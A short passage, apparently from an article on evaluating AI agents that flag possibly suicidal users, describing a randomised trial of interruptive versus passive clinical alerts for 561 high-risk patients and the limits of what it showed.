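Leaving half the flagged users with the agent would be unacceptable when they may be suicidal, but a company could still randomise how it responds to them. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a trial of this kind with 561 patients whom a statistical model flagged as high-risk. Their clinicians received either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a notice that didn't, and the pop-up led to more face-to-face risk assessments. The trial wasn't designed to show whether those assessments prevented suicide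 attempts, which would require a far larger trial.
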